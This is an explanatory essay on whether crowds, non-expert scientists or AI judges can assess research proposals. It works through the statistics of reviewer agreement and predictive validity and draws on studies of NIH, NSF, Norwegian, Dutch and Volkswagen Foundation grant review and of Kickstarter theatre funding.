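# Can non-experts, or AI systems, judge the quality of research proposals?

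## What it means to judge a proposal well, and how it is measured

Scientists usually have to win funding before they can do their work. They apply with a research proposal, which describes work not yet done, so the funder has to judge it on its promise rather than its results. Funders have long left that judgement to scientists who work on or near the proposal's topic, a practice called grant peer review. A few of these experts score each proposal, a panel often meets to discuss the borderline cases, and the funder supports proposals in ranked order until the money runs out. Contests that invite anyone to submit solutions to a stated problem mostly work the same way, with an expert jury in place of the reviewers.

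Funders sometimes receive more proposals than their expert reviewers can read. The European Research Council, which funds researcher-led projects in all fields of science, received 7,710 proposals in its latest call for early-career scientists, 60.4% more than the year before, and expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). If, say, three reviewers read each proposal, that call needs about 23,000 readings. Contests can have an even greater shortage of reviewers. In 2008 Google offered $10 million for ideas that would help as many people as possible and received more than 150,000. It could not read them all by its own deadline, as CIO's *Google swamped with ideas to change the world* reported. More than 3,000 employees eventually did the reading, according to Google's *Announcing Project 10^100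 idea themes* (2009), and few of them can have been specialists in the ideas they read.

Funders are now deliberately looking for other reviewers. In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, announced that it would have applicants review one another's proposals more often, test a first sift by its own staff, and run AI over past applications to see whether it would have made the same decisions. CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, had already gone further. In a call for cybersecurity research, it used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and within ten days CRANE promised to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by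 ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

A non-expert or AI system may judge proposals badly by turning down ones that expert reviewers would have funded, or by turning down ones that would have led to good research. Detecting these two failures takes different evidence, though people often treat them as the same because they assume experts can tell which proposals will succeed. A researcher can check whether non-experts or an AI system rank proposals as experts do by comparing the two sets of scores. Checking whether either ranking predicts success also requires waiting to see how the research turns out.

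Most studies measure only agreement with experts because a proposal's quality can take so long to become clear. Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues (2025), in *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems*, point out that it can take years or decades to see how good a solution to a problem like climate change was. They therefore use an expert jury's verdict as the closest available substitute, while granting that it is not an objective measure of quality. Klein and Garcia, who tested quick ways of filtering ideas, likewise paid participants for picking out the 19 ideas that an expert committee had rated good or excellent. UKRI's trial on past applications has the same design, so it can show how closely AI would have reproduced the old decisions but not whether those decisions were good.

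Agreement with experts in fact tells us very little about forecasting, and a small calculation shows how little. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together: 1 for perfect step, 0 for no relation. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of non-experts correlates with the experts at a = 0.6, and that the experts' scores correlate with later success at b = 0.3. The non-experts' correlation with success can then lie anywhere in the range

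ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here runs from −0.58 to 0.94. The non-experts could be far better forecasters than the experts or much worse than a coin, and their agreement with the experts would look the same.

### Kinds of non-expert

Gimpel and colleagues describe a crowd as the general public, or some selected community, whose members need no particular skill, so what they know can vary widely. A member of the public can say whether a project's aim matters to them and whether the applicant explains it clearly, but cannot tell whether the method will fail or whether another laboratory has already tried it.

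Customers may not know how a product works, but they know whether they want it. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, collected about 40 consumers' opinions on whether they would buy a product based on each idea. When the question is whether a product will sell, customers rather than engineers are arguably the experts. But their answers are not evidence of how well they could choose between two projects in structural biology.

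Scientists from another field are a third kind of outsider. They know what a control group is for and can recognise an unrealistic timetable, but they do not know which approaches to the topic have failed or which questions specialists consider settled. Distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, may rely heavily on such people when a funding call is broad.

An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares proposals in place of a person, fits none of these descriptions. Its training text includes a lot of specialist literature, so it may already have covered the topic. Only testing can show how much that helps it judge a proposal for something new. A funder can also ask one model the same question a hundred times, but this is not statistically equivalent to asking a hundred people, and the difference matters a lot.

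### Reliability

To measure how well a judge scores quality, we first need to define quality. Girotra and colleagues treat the quality of a raw idea as its expected value, assuming that whoever develops it will spend resources on it in the best way. Nobody can observe that value, so each judge's score is an estimate of it, which statisticians write as quality plus error.

Reliability is the extent to which the same proposals would get the same scores from another set of judges of the same kind. If the proposals differ in quality with variance q² (variance being the usual measure of spread), and a judge's errors have variance s², then the reliability of a single judge is

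r = q² / (q² + s²)

or the share of the spread in scores that comes from the proposals and not from who happened to read them. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the correlation one would expect between the scores of two such judges working separately. Researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called the intraclass correlation. There is also test-retest reliability, the consistency of one reviewer's scores over time, which *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes from agreement between reviewers. Most research on grants concerns the agreement between reviewers.

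*A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) summarizes earlier work in which the reliability of single grant reviewers ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) quotes a convention that counts anything under 0.4 as low.

Reviewers who read a proposal carefully can still disagree because they weigh criteria differently. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary applicants who both want to study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other works on a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists yet. A reviewer who gives more weight to feasibility will prefer the English project, while one who gives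 more weight to the worth of the question may well prefer the other. Their disagreement still counts as error when agreement is measured. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research on grant review, attributing low agreement more to the task's many dimensions than to incompetent reviewers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The agreement rate between two panels is the share of proposals on which they make the same yes-or-no funding decision. It is high when most proposals are rejected, even if both panels choose at random. If two panels each fund 20 of 100 proposals by lottery, on average they will both fund 4 (20% of 20) and both reject 64 (80% of 80), so they will agree on 68. At the European Research Council's success rate of about one in 20, two lotteries would agree on 90.5% of decisions, but only about 19 of the roughly 385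 proposals funded by each would be the same.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two panels agree no more often than lotteries would, and 1 when they always agree. If the two illustrative panels now read the proposals and still fund 20 each, they might agree on 80 of the 100 decisions. They would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The 20 disagreements are 10 proposals that only the first panel funds and 10 that only the second funds, so the panels have 10 winners in common. If one panel funds a proposal, there is therefore an even chance that the other does too.

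Kappa also depends on the share of proposals funded. If each panel had funded 50 of the 100, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Agreement rates from schemes that fund different shares of proposals are therefore not comparable until they are corrected for chance. For comparison, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found a mean kappa of 0.17 between reviewers of journal manuscripts.

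When the decision is a plain yes or no, kappa ignores how far apart two panels ranked a proposal. If the funding line falls between 20th and 21st place, a proposal that one panel ranks 20th and the other 21st counts as a full disagreement, just as if the second panel had ranked it last. Correlations keep that information, so many studies report them instead. But a correlation covers the whole list, including the many proposals that nobody was going to fund.

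### What pooling can repair

A single unreliable judge is less of a problem than it seems, because errors that differ from judge to judge partly cancel in an average. A panel, in the sense that matters for the arithmetic, is any set of judges whose scores somebody combines, whether or not they ever talk. The average of their scores, or their majority verdict, is the pooled score. If k judges have independent errors, the variance of the error in their average falls from s² to s²/k, while the differences in quality between proposals stay as they were. Put s²/k in place of s² in the expression for r, and the reliability of the pooled score comes out as

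kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If non-experts had an individual reliability of 0.15, lower than the published figures for grant reviewers, seven of them together would reach 1.05 / 1.90, or 0.55, and a hundred would reach 15 / 15.85, or 0.95. The gains shrink quickly, so going from one judge to seven raises reliability about as much as going from seven to a hundred.

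Turned around, the formula gives the number of judges that a funder needs for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If a single judge's reliability is 0.2, an illustrative figure, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 judges per proposal. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2020) examines this question for the National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, using data from an experiment with 412 scientists. Few funders could find 16 specialists for each proposal. Members of the public are easier to recruit, and the statistical case for asking them rests largely on that, because a hundred of them can be more consistent than three experts even though each may be a worse judge.

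### What pooling cannot repair

The formula assumes that each judge goes wrong in a private way. Judges of the same kind often go wrong together. Members of the public may all warm to a confident writing style, and specialists may all undervalue a method that their field has not yet adopted. Let c stand for the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the error in the pooled score is then

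s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

When c is zero, this is the s²/k of the previous calculation. When c is above zero, the second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same. At an illustrative c of 0.3, the error variance is 0.40s² for a panel of 7 and 0.31s² for a panel of 100. Adding more people can't bring it below 0.30s², which is the shared error.

Measuring reliability does not reveal mistakes that all the judges share. A second panel of the same kind makes the same mistakes, so the two panels agree, and the calculation attributes their agreement to quality. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the mistake that all the judges share has a variance of 1, and each judge's private error has a variance of 8. Two judges' scores then correlate at 2/10, or 0.2, similar to the correlation between ordinary grant reviewers.

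| Judges in the panel | Reliability of the pooled score | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The middle column shows that a hundred judges together give a very consistent score, but that score is half quality and half a mistake they share. The column alone can't show how accurate the panel is, because a larger shared mistake would leave the judges just as consistent while moving their score further from the truth.

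Shared error affects AI judges most. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had a model score each application ten times with varied prompts and averaged the results. This is a sensible way to reduce variation between runs, but all ten runs come from the same model, so averaging can't remove the errors it makes every time. People who discuss proposals before scoring them may have a milder form of this problem, since one member's misreading can spread to the others. The formula suggests lowering c by using judges with different backgrounds, or models from different developers, rather than just adding more judges of the same kind.

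### The ceiling that noisy experts set

Suppose now that a researcher has a large panel of non-experts and wants to know whether it ranks proposals as experts do. The experts' own scores are noisy, and no panel can match noise. If the two panels have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and their private errors are independent, the correlation between their pooled scores cannot exceed

√(R₁ × R₂)

The hundred non-experts from before have a combined reliability of 0.95. If we compare them with three experts whose individual reliability is an illustrative 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the experts a combined reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. The ceiling on the correlation between the two groups is then √(0.95 × 0.43), or 0.64. Even if both groups had exactly the same idea of what makes a proposal good, a researcher would on average see a correlation of only 0.64, and might report that the public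 agrees with experts "moderately". With nine experts and the same non-experts, the ceiling rises to 0.81.

A fair way to read such a study is therefore to divide the observed correlation by the ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.64 implies that the underlying judgements correlate at about 0.70. If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected figure will be too high, sometimes above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

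*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* notes that low agreement among reviewers limits how well any outside method can agree with them. An outside judge can still agree with reviewers more than they agree with one another. If single reviewers have a reliability of 0.2, two of them correlate at 0.2, while a perfectly consistent judge with the same idea of quality would correlate with either of them at √0.2, or about 0.45. A crowd or an AI system that agrees with experts better than the experts agree among themselves may therefore do so because of averaging rather than better insight into proposals.

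Agreement with experts can also overstate how well non-experts judge proposals. If both groups reward polished prose, this shared preference raises the correlation between their scores. Only a comparison with the proposals' later outcomes can reveal the problem.

### Predictive validity and range restriction

Predictive validity is how well scores given before the work forecast how the work turned out, and researchers normally express it as a correlation between the two. Noise in the experts' scores also limits this correlation. The pooled scores of the three illustrative experts have a reliability of 0.43, so they cannot correlate with any later result at more than √0.43, or 0.65, even if that result is measured perfectly. In practice, outcome measures are imperfect too. Studies of grants mostly count publications and citations, which reflect fashion and the size of a field as well as the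 merit of the work. If the outcome measure has an illustrative reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation falls to 0.46.

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that past studies of grant review found either no link or a weak one between reviewers' scores and citation-based measures. Reviewers may be unable to foresee success. It may also be that they can, but the scores are too noisy or the outcome measures too crude to detect it.

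Another explanation is that studies can follow only the projects a funder paid for, which are the ones its reviewers scored highly. The following example uses illustrative figures for eight proposals, where a higher number means a better score or a better eventual result.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
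| Later result | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight proposals, the correlation between score and result is 0.76, and every proposal in the upper half by score did better than every proposal in the lower half. But if the funder pays for only E, F, G and H, A to D are never carried out, and the correlation among the remaining four is exactly zero. An evaluator who sees only those four will report that the panel's scores were worthless. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation that occurs when a study covers only proposals that already passed a selection.

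Selecting only strong proposals also lowers reliability, which is the share of the spread in scores that comes from differences in quality. Selection removes most of those differences but doesn't change the judges' errors. If quality and error both have an illustrative variance of 1, a single judge's reliability is 0.5. If keeping only strong proposals cuts the variance in quality to 0.2, the same judge's reliability drops to 0.17. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real grant scores to show that estimated reliability can easily be zero among top proposals even when reviewers agree well over the full range.

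A researcher can get around the problem by having judges score proposals of all levels of quality, or by tracing rejected projects that were funded elsewhere. The second method is complicated by the fact that a grant changes what a project can achieve, so comparisons between funded and unfunded work are not on equal terms.

The right range depends on what the funder wants the judges for. Girotra and colleagues argue that most organisations trying to innovate would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than a hundred merely good ones. For that purpose, separating hopeless proposals from decent ones is only the easy part of the judges' job. A funder that wants to remove the weakest half of a pile, as CRANE did, needs judges only for that part. The panel in the table would remove the weakest half without a mistake, but it would be no help in ordering the four remaining proposals.

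## Grant reviewers scoring the same proposals: how far experts agree

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a test of whether NIH reviewers agree with one another. Because researchers cannot get the records of real NIH reviews, the team simulated the process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications, all of which the NIH had eventually funded. The team called applications "excellent" if they were funded at the first attempt and "good" if they were funded only after revision. Each reviewer first worked alone, listing an application's strengths and weaknesses and giving it a score.

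The reviewers did not agree on the applications' scores or on their strengths and weaknesses. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the university's account of the work, the scores for one application differed as much as if the reviewers had read different applications. Each reviewer gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but the same list of weaknesses could lower the score a little with one reviewer and a lot with another.

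NIH reviewers also meet to discuss applications. The same team had studied that stage earlier, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on the same scale as kappa. In slides presented to the NIH (2017), the team reported an alpha of 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within a panel but was −0.05 between panels. Reviewers had come to agree with the rest of their panel but not with other panels, so discussion had turned private errors into shared ones, in the terms of the previous section.

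### How much the narrow range explains

All 25 applications were good enough to win a grant, so range restriction would have lowered the measured agreement. To estimate roughly how much of the result this could explain, suppose that a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.25 across all submitted proposals and that the funder pays for the top fifth. If the funder's original panel had ranked the proposals perfectly, selection would have removed about 78% of the variance in quality, and the single reviewer's reliability among the winners would be 0.07. But the original panel was noisy too, so some mediocre proposals got through and some strong ones did not. If the panel's pooled score had a reliability of 0.5, selection would have removed only about 39% of the variance, and the single reviewer's reliability among the winners would be 0.17.

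Twenty-five applications are too few to reliably tell either figure from zero, and the 0.08 in the team's slides falls between them. The narrow range can therefore account for most of the gap between the Wisconsin result and other studies' results. It could account for all of it only if the NIH's first decisions were close to perfect, which the Wisconsin team gave good reasons to doubt.

Studies with a wider range of proposals find more agreement. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies in which the pooled scores had reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50, but several of those studies covered only strong applications, such as the top 18%. When researchers analysed the full range of applications from two sources, the reliabilities were 0.61 and 0.64. These figures are for several reviewers combined, and if each application had three reviewers, a single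 reviewer's reliability would be about 0.35.

Reviewers can disagree even when proposals vary widely in quality. The experiment with 412 scientists mentioned in the previous section used 48 NIH proposals, half funded and half rejected, and found low agreement on every part of the NIH's scoring scheme. Reviewers for one British funder had a reliability below 0.20.

The largest body of evidence comes from Norway, where Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* Depending on the funder, reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer's score and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score of all an application's reviewers. The researchers had expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores were about 15% further from their colleagues'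 average. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder cases, but the study provides no evidence that closer expertise increases agreement.

Reviewers agree most often about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases when it was poor, and in 33–35% when it was among the best. The pairs' level of expertise made almost no difference. Expert judgment is therefore a fairly dependable standard for screening out weak proposals, but a poor one for judging the strongest, on which funding decisions mostly depend.

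One large data set seems to contradict these findings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a European Union scheme for researchers' training and mobility, reports very high agreement among groups of three expert reviewers, even before they met. It attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals. High quality would bring the scores close together, because most reviewers would give most proposals high marks, but it would not make the reviewers good at ranking them. If three reviewers gave every proposal 90 out of 100, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would not help the funder choose between proposals.

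### Funded and rejected proposals at the National Science Foundation

The classic study of agreement was designed to avoid the narrow range. In the late 1970s the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole, later joined by the statistician Gary Simon, took 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research outside medicine. In each of three fields, chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, they chose 25 proposals the NSF had funded and 25 it had rejected. They sent the proposals to new reviewers by post, as the NSF did, and compared the new ranking with the NSF's decisions.

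Cole, Cole and Simon reported in *Science* in 1981 that the new reviewers would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions. The NSF had funded half of the proposals in the sample, so a lottery would have reversed half. Kappa is therefore about 0.5, midway between a lottery and perfect agreement. The *Science News* headline *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (1981) was based on that calculation. Reviewer disagreement probably didn't cause all the reversals, because NSF staff made the final decisions and could depart from the scores.

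The physicists agreed with one another no more than the economists did. Cole concluded in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that the cause was a lack of consensus about work at the frontier, not bias or a defect in the review system. He thought this was true of scientists in every discipline, however much they agree about what is in the textbooks. The Norwegian data fit this reasonably well. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the difference was only 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. If Cole is right, an outsider who fails to match the experts on a frontier proposal may not be missing anything the experts know, because the experts have no common view.

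### Two Dutch panels, and reviewers who never saw the proposal

In 2018, the Dutch Research Council, the main public funder of science in the Netherlands, ran a competition for €800,000 grants to early-career researchers in the social sciences and humanities. For each of the eight regular panels, it set up a shadow panel whose scores did not count. Two regular and two shadow panellists scored each of the 182 applications, and the council matched both groups of panellists to the applications by expertise.

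In *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (2024), Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt checked whether a shadow panellist and a regular panellist put the same pairs of grant applications in the same order, based on their scores. When both had read the full applications, they agreed on 58.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This percentage can be turned into a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges whose scores correlate at ρ will put a pair of proposals in the same order with probability

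1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

so 58.9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, close to the top of the Norwegian range. That is the figure for one panellist against another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two panellists would correlate at 0.43 with the average of two others, and the two averages would order about 64% of pairs alike.

The council also withheld the research proposal from 21 of the 41 shadow panellists, chosen at random, and gave them only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary. These panellists agreed with the regular ones, who had read everything, on 55.2% of pairs. That was 3.7 percentage points lower than for the other shadow panellists, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Simsek and colleagues reassigned panellists to the two groups at random, they got a gap at least that large 43% of the time. They concluded that funders could make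 much the same first selection from CVs and summaries, and save applicants and reviewers a great deal of work.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Agreement between panellists who had read the text was only 8.9 points above guessing, so a loss of 3.7 points would be about two fifths of that margin. The experiment, with 41 shadow panellists, was too small to show whether the loss is real. The text may add nothing, or it may account for a good part of the little agreement experts reach.

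On separate criteria, panellists who had read everything agreed on 59.7% of pairs when scoring the applicant's record, but on only 53.4% when scoring the proposed research and 52.6% when scoring its usefulness to society. Reading a proposal's text can hardly make panellists agree if they disagree about whether its plan is any good. Their agreement about the record may come partly from a shared error, such as overrating famous journals and universities.

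Anyone who tests non-experts on research ideas alone, with the applicant's name and record removed, is asking them to match experts on the part of the application where experts agree least. The non-experts' agreement with the experts will be low even if the non-experts judge ideas just as well.

### Six hundred reviewers and the same list of faults

Reviewers may disagree because they notice different things in a proposal, or because they notice the same things and weigh them differently. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* separates these causes by giving everyone the same findings. Its 605 participants, all with recent experience of NIH-style review, read invented summaries instead of proposals and scored them from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The summaries were like those a lead reviewer writes for the rest of a panel.

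Each participant saw one summary of an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses, and 55% gave it the same overall score, a 2. Each also saw one summary with faults in the scientific approach, the investigator's record, or both. When both had faults, the most common overall score was 5, but only 29% gave it, and the spread of scores was nearly 50% wider than for the flawless proposal. Participants scoring the same proposal read identical lists of strengths and weaknesses, so these differences can only come from how they weighed the faults. The Wisconsin team had also found that reviewers lacked a shared way to convert weaknesses into scores.

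The published reliability was 0.61 for the flawless summary and 0.26 to 0.28 for the faulty ones. The researchers calculated these figures across the six scores that participants gave to a single summary, so they measure how far reviewers agree that, say, its approach is weaker than its laboratory facilities. They do not measure how far reviewers would agree in ranking several proposals, so they are not comparable with the figures from other studies.

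Two weeks later, 83 of the participants scored the same summaries again, which helps separate lasting differences in reviewers' standards from passing mood or inattention. Lasting differences accounted for about 61% of the spread in overall scores for the flawless proposal, which everyone had rated. For the three kinds of faulty summary the figures were 0%, 53% and 62%, but these are rough because only 26 to 30 people had scored each. A good part of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences in how much reviewers think a fault should lower the score.

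Even so, the average scores were in a sensible order: 1.95 for the flawless proposal, 2.78 with a doubtful investigator, 3.49 with a doubtful approach, and 4.03 with both. Averaging across hundreds of reviewers clearly separated proposals that individual reviewers scored inconsistently.

### Applicants judging one another

Funders cannot hire hundreds of experts per proposal, but they can ask applicants to review each other's proposals. In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, tested this method, called distributed peer review, alongside its usual panel. Both assessed the same 140 proposals for interdisciplinary projects in the humanities and social sciences. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as reviewers*. Some of the co-authors were foundation staff.

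The 323 applicants and co-applicants scored four or five proposals each, without seeing the applicants' names. Each proposal got about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest scores, averaged the rest and ranked the proposals. On the usual track, the foundation's staff narrowed the proposals to 70. Two of the eight panel members then reviewed each remaining proposal, and the panel met to discuss 42.

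The applicants' scores picked ten proposals and the panel picked eleven, with three in common. The foundation's board funded both lists, 18 projects in all. The two methods agreed on 125 of 140 decisions, or 89%, but picking ten and eleven proposals at random would be expected to give 86% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. The Volkswagen Foundation nevertheless reports a high level of agreement in its own summary, because eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's discussion. The applicants and the panel did largely agree on which proposals deserved serious consideration, since a random ten would have included only about three of the 42 discussed.

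The panel isn't necessarily a better judge than the applicants. Butters and colleagues could not compare the projects' results, because the projects had barely begun, but they tested how much the applicants' ranking depended on chance. They repeatedly drew reviews at random from those the applicants had written and ranked the proposals again. Across 500 draws, an average of 5.5 of the original ten winners won again. About a quarter of the 140 proposals never won, and none won every time. A new set of applicants would probably have chosen fewer than 5.5 of the original winners, because each draw reused the reviews behind the original ranking.

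The cause is that a single review is very unreliable. Differences between proposals made up only 8.9% of the variance in scores. Another 20.0% came from some reviewers being more generous than others, and the remaining 71% from noise and from reviewers reacting differently to the same proposal. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten such reviews have a pooled reliability of about 0.49. Without the highest and lowest scores, the share due to proposals rises to 19.1%, but that figure overstates how far reviewers agree, since removing the most extreme scores makes the rest agree more whatever the proposals are like.

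Scores from a given pool of reviewers become more stable as their number grows, and the trial's own analysis shows this happening. The improvement is very slow. At a reliability of 0.089, reaching a pooled reliability of 0.8 takes about 41 reviews per proposal. Stafford, one of the study's co-authors, therefore goes too far in the commentary *Distributed Peer Review* by arguing that no number of extra reviews would ever produce a stable ranking. Stafford also suspects that reviewers weigh the criteria differently, which seems better founded. If so, an average score is a compromise between several ideas of quality, and it would shift if the funder recruited a different mix of reviewers.

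The trial also offers early evidence on how scientists from other fields score proposals. Roughly a third of the reviews came from applicants whose main discipline differed from the proposal's, and they gave only very slightly higher scores than reviewers from the same discipline. Applicants rated the fit between their knowledge and the proposal almost as highly as panel members did (4.9 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale). The call was for projects that cross disciplines, so results might well differ for a call in a single field such as structural biology.

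Astronomers had tried the method earlier to allocate telescope time. At the European Southern Observatory, 167 applicants each judged eight proposals that the usual committees were also reviewing. The applicants agreed with one another about as often as the committee members did, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*.

### What a non-expert panel has to match

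On this measure, a non-expert panel does as well as we can ask if it agrees with an expert panel as closely as a second expert panel would. The Norwegian figures are the best basis for estimating that level of agreement, because they come from a very large number of real reviews and a wide range of applications. If a single expert's reliability is between 0.18 and 0.29, a panel of three has a pooled reliability between 0.40 and 0.55, which is also the expected correlation between two such panels. The other rows of the table are calculated from this correlation, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

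| How agreement is measured | Lottery | A second panel of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between pooled scores | 0 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Pairs of proposals put in the same order | 50% | 63–69% |
| Winners in common, if a fifth of proposals win | 20% | 38–47% |

If members of the public agree with a three-person expert panel on two thirds of pairs of proposals, they agree with it about as often as another three experts would. The benchmark for agreement with a single expert is lower, at 56–59% of pairs, which is about the rate the Dutch panellists reached. The benchmark rises with the number of experts and falls if the study covers only proposals that have already passed a selection.

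If a large non-expert panel shared the experts' idea of quality, averaging its scores could raise its correlation with the panel of three past these figures, to at most 0.63 to 0.74. Any panel whose correlation with three independent experts is well above that range has probably benefited from something other than good judgement, such as having seen the experts' scores.

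## Theatre projects and household products: crowds judging what they might buy

Some crowds already decide which projects get money, so researchers can compare their choices with those of experts. On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, anyone can describe a project, set a target and a deadline, and ask the public to fund it. Backers pay only if pledges reach the target in time. They get a reward, such as a ticket to the play or one of the finished products, but no share of any profits, so many are in effect customers. Like grant reviewers, they judge a description of something that does not exist yet.

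### Theatre projects on Kickstarter

Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared how Kickstarter backers and experts judged theatre projects, where they thought the two groups' preferences might differ greatly. They recruited a national panel of 30 arts experts to judge 120 projects from the site. Each expert judged sets of six projects, three that had reached their funding target and three that had failed, without knowing which were which.

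The experts generally gave better scores to the projects that the crowd had funded, so the two groups agreed more often than they would have by chance. In about 75% of the disagreements between an expert and the crowd, the crowd had funded a project that the expert would have turned down.

The 75% does not show that the crowd found good projects the experts missed. The following illustrative figures for 100 projects would give the same percentage.

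| | Crowd funded it | Crowd did not fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert would fund it | 20 | 10 |
| Expert would not fund it | 30 | 40 |

The expert and the crowd disagree on 40 of the 100 projects, and the crowd funded 30 of those 40. The crowd funded 50 projects in all, though, while this expert would fund only 30. When one judge approves more projects than another, the more generous judge will have approved most of the projects they disagree on. The two agree on the other 60 projects, but they would agree on about 50 if the crowd had picked its 50 at random, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.2.

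The 75% also depends on Mollick and Nanda's sample, in which half of the projects had succeeded. On Kickstarter as a whole, more campaigns fail than succeed, according to *Financing the cultural and creative industries through crowdfunding*. If only 25 of the 100 projects had succeeded, and the expert still liked 40% of the successful ones and 20% of the failures, 15 projects would have appealed only to the crowd and 15 only to the expert. The 75% would then be 50%, even though the judges' tastes had not changed.

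Mollick and Nanda also compared the later results of projects chosen only by the crowd with those of projects chosen by both the crowd and the experts, and found no quantitative or qualitative differences. If the experts had good reasons for turning down the projects only the crowd chose, those projects should have done worse, so this is some evidence that the experts' extra caution was unnecessary.

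The evidence is weak because the sample was small. About 60 of the projects had been funded. If they split as in the table, both groups approved of 24 and the crowd alone approved of the other 36. If about 70% of projects turn out well, the success rates of these two sets of projects would have to differ by roughly 24 percentage points for a standard statistical test to detect the difference, so the experts could have been right about many projects without the comparison showing it. The comparison also leaves out projects that only the experts liked, because those campaigns raised no money on Kickstarter, so it can't show whether those projects would have done better.

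Mollick and Nanda think crowdfunding can complement expert decisions by giving each project more than one chance, which reduces the number of good projects that go unfunded. In the table, experts alone would fund 30 projects, and 60 would get money if either group's approval were enough. Arts funders pay nothing for the additional 30, since backers spend their own money. But a research funder with a fixed budget would have to drop one of its experts' choices for each of the crowd's choices it added.

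### What backers respond to, and whom they follow

Backers tended to support theatre campaigns that offered many reward levels, posted updates, and included pictures and videos. *Financing the cultural and creative industries through crowdfunding*, which summarizes earlier research, also links success to a pitch video, the founder's use of social media, and the number of updates.

These features may be useful signs of quality. Someone who cannot organise a short video may not be able to organise a play, and a generous range of rewards suggests the creator has thought about the audience. But a creator can improve a campaign page without improving the play. Updates are particularly hard to interpret because success may also lead to updates, since a creator with hundreds of backers has more reason to post news than one with three.

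Backers also respond to one another, which researchers call herding. A Kickstarter page shows how much money the project has raised, and people may take a large total as a sign that the project is good. They may also not want to be the only one paying. Herding is hard to detect from ordinary campaign records, because a good project would attract both early and late backers even if none of them looked at the total.

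An experiment described in *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* avoided this difficulty. The researchers took 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects and gave money to 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the projects given money, 70% later attracted other donations, compared with 39% of the rest. Because the gifts were assigned at random, better quality cannot explain the difference. In a second study, doubling the gift did not double the success, so having an early supporter seems to matter more than the size of the support.

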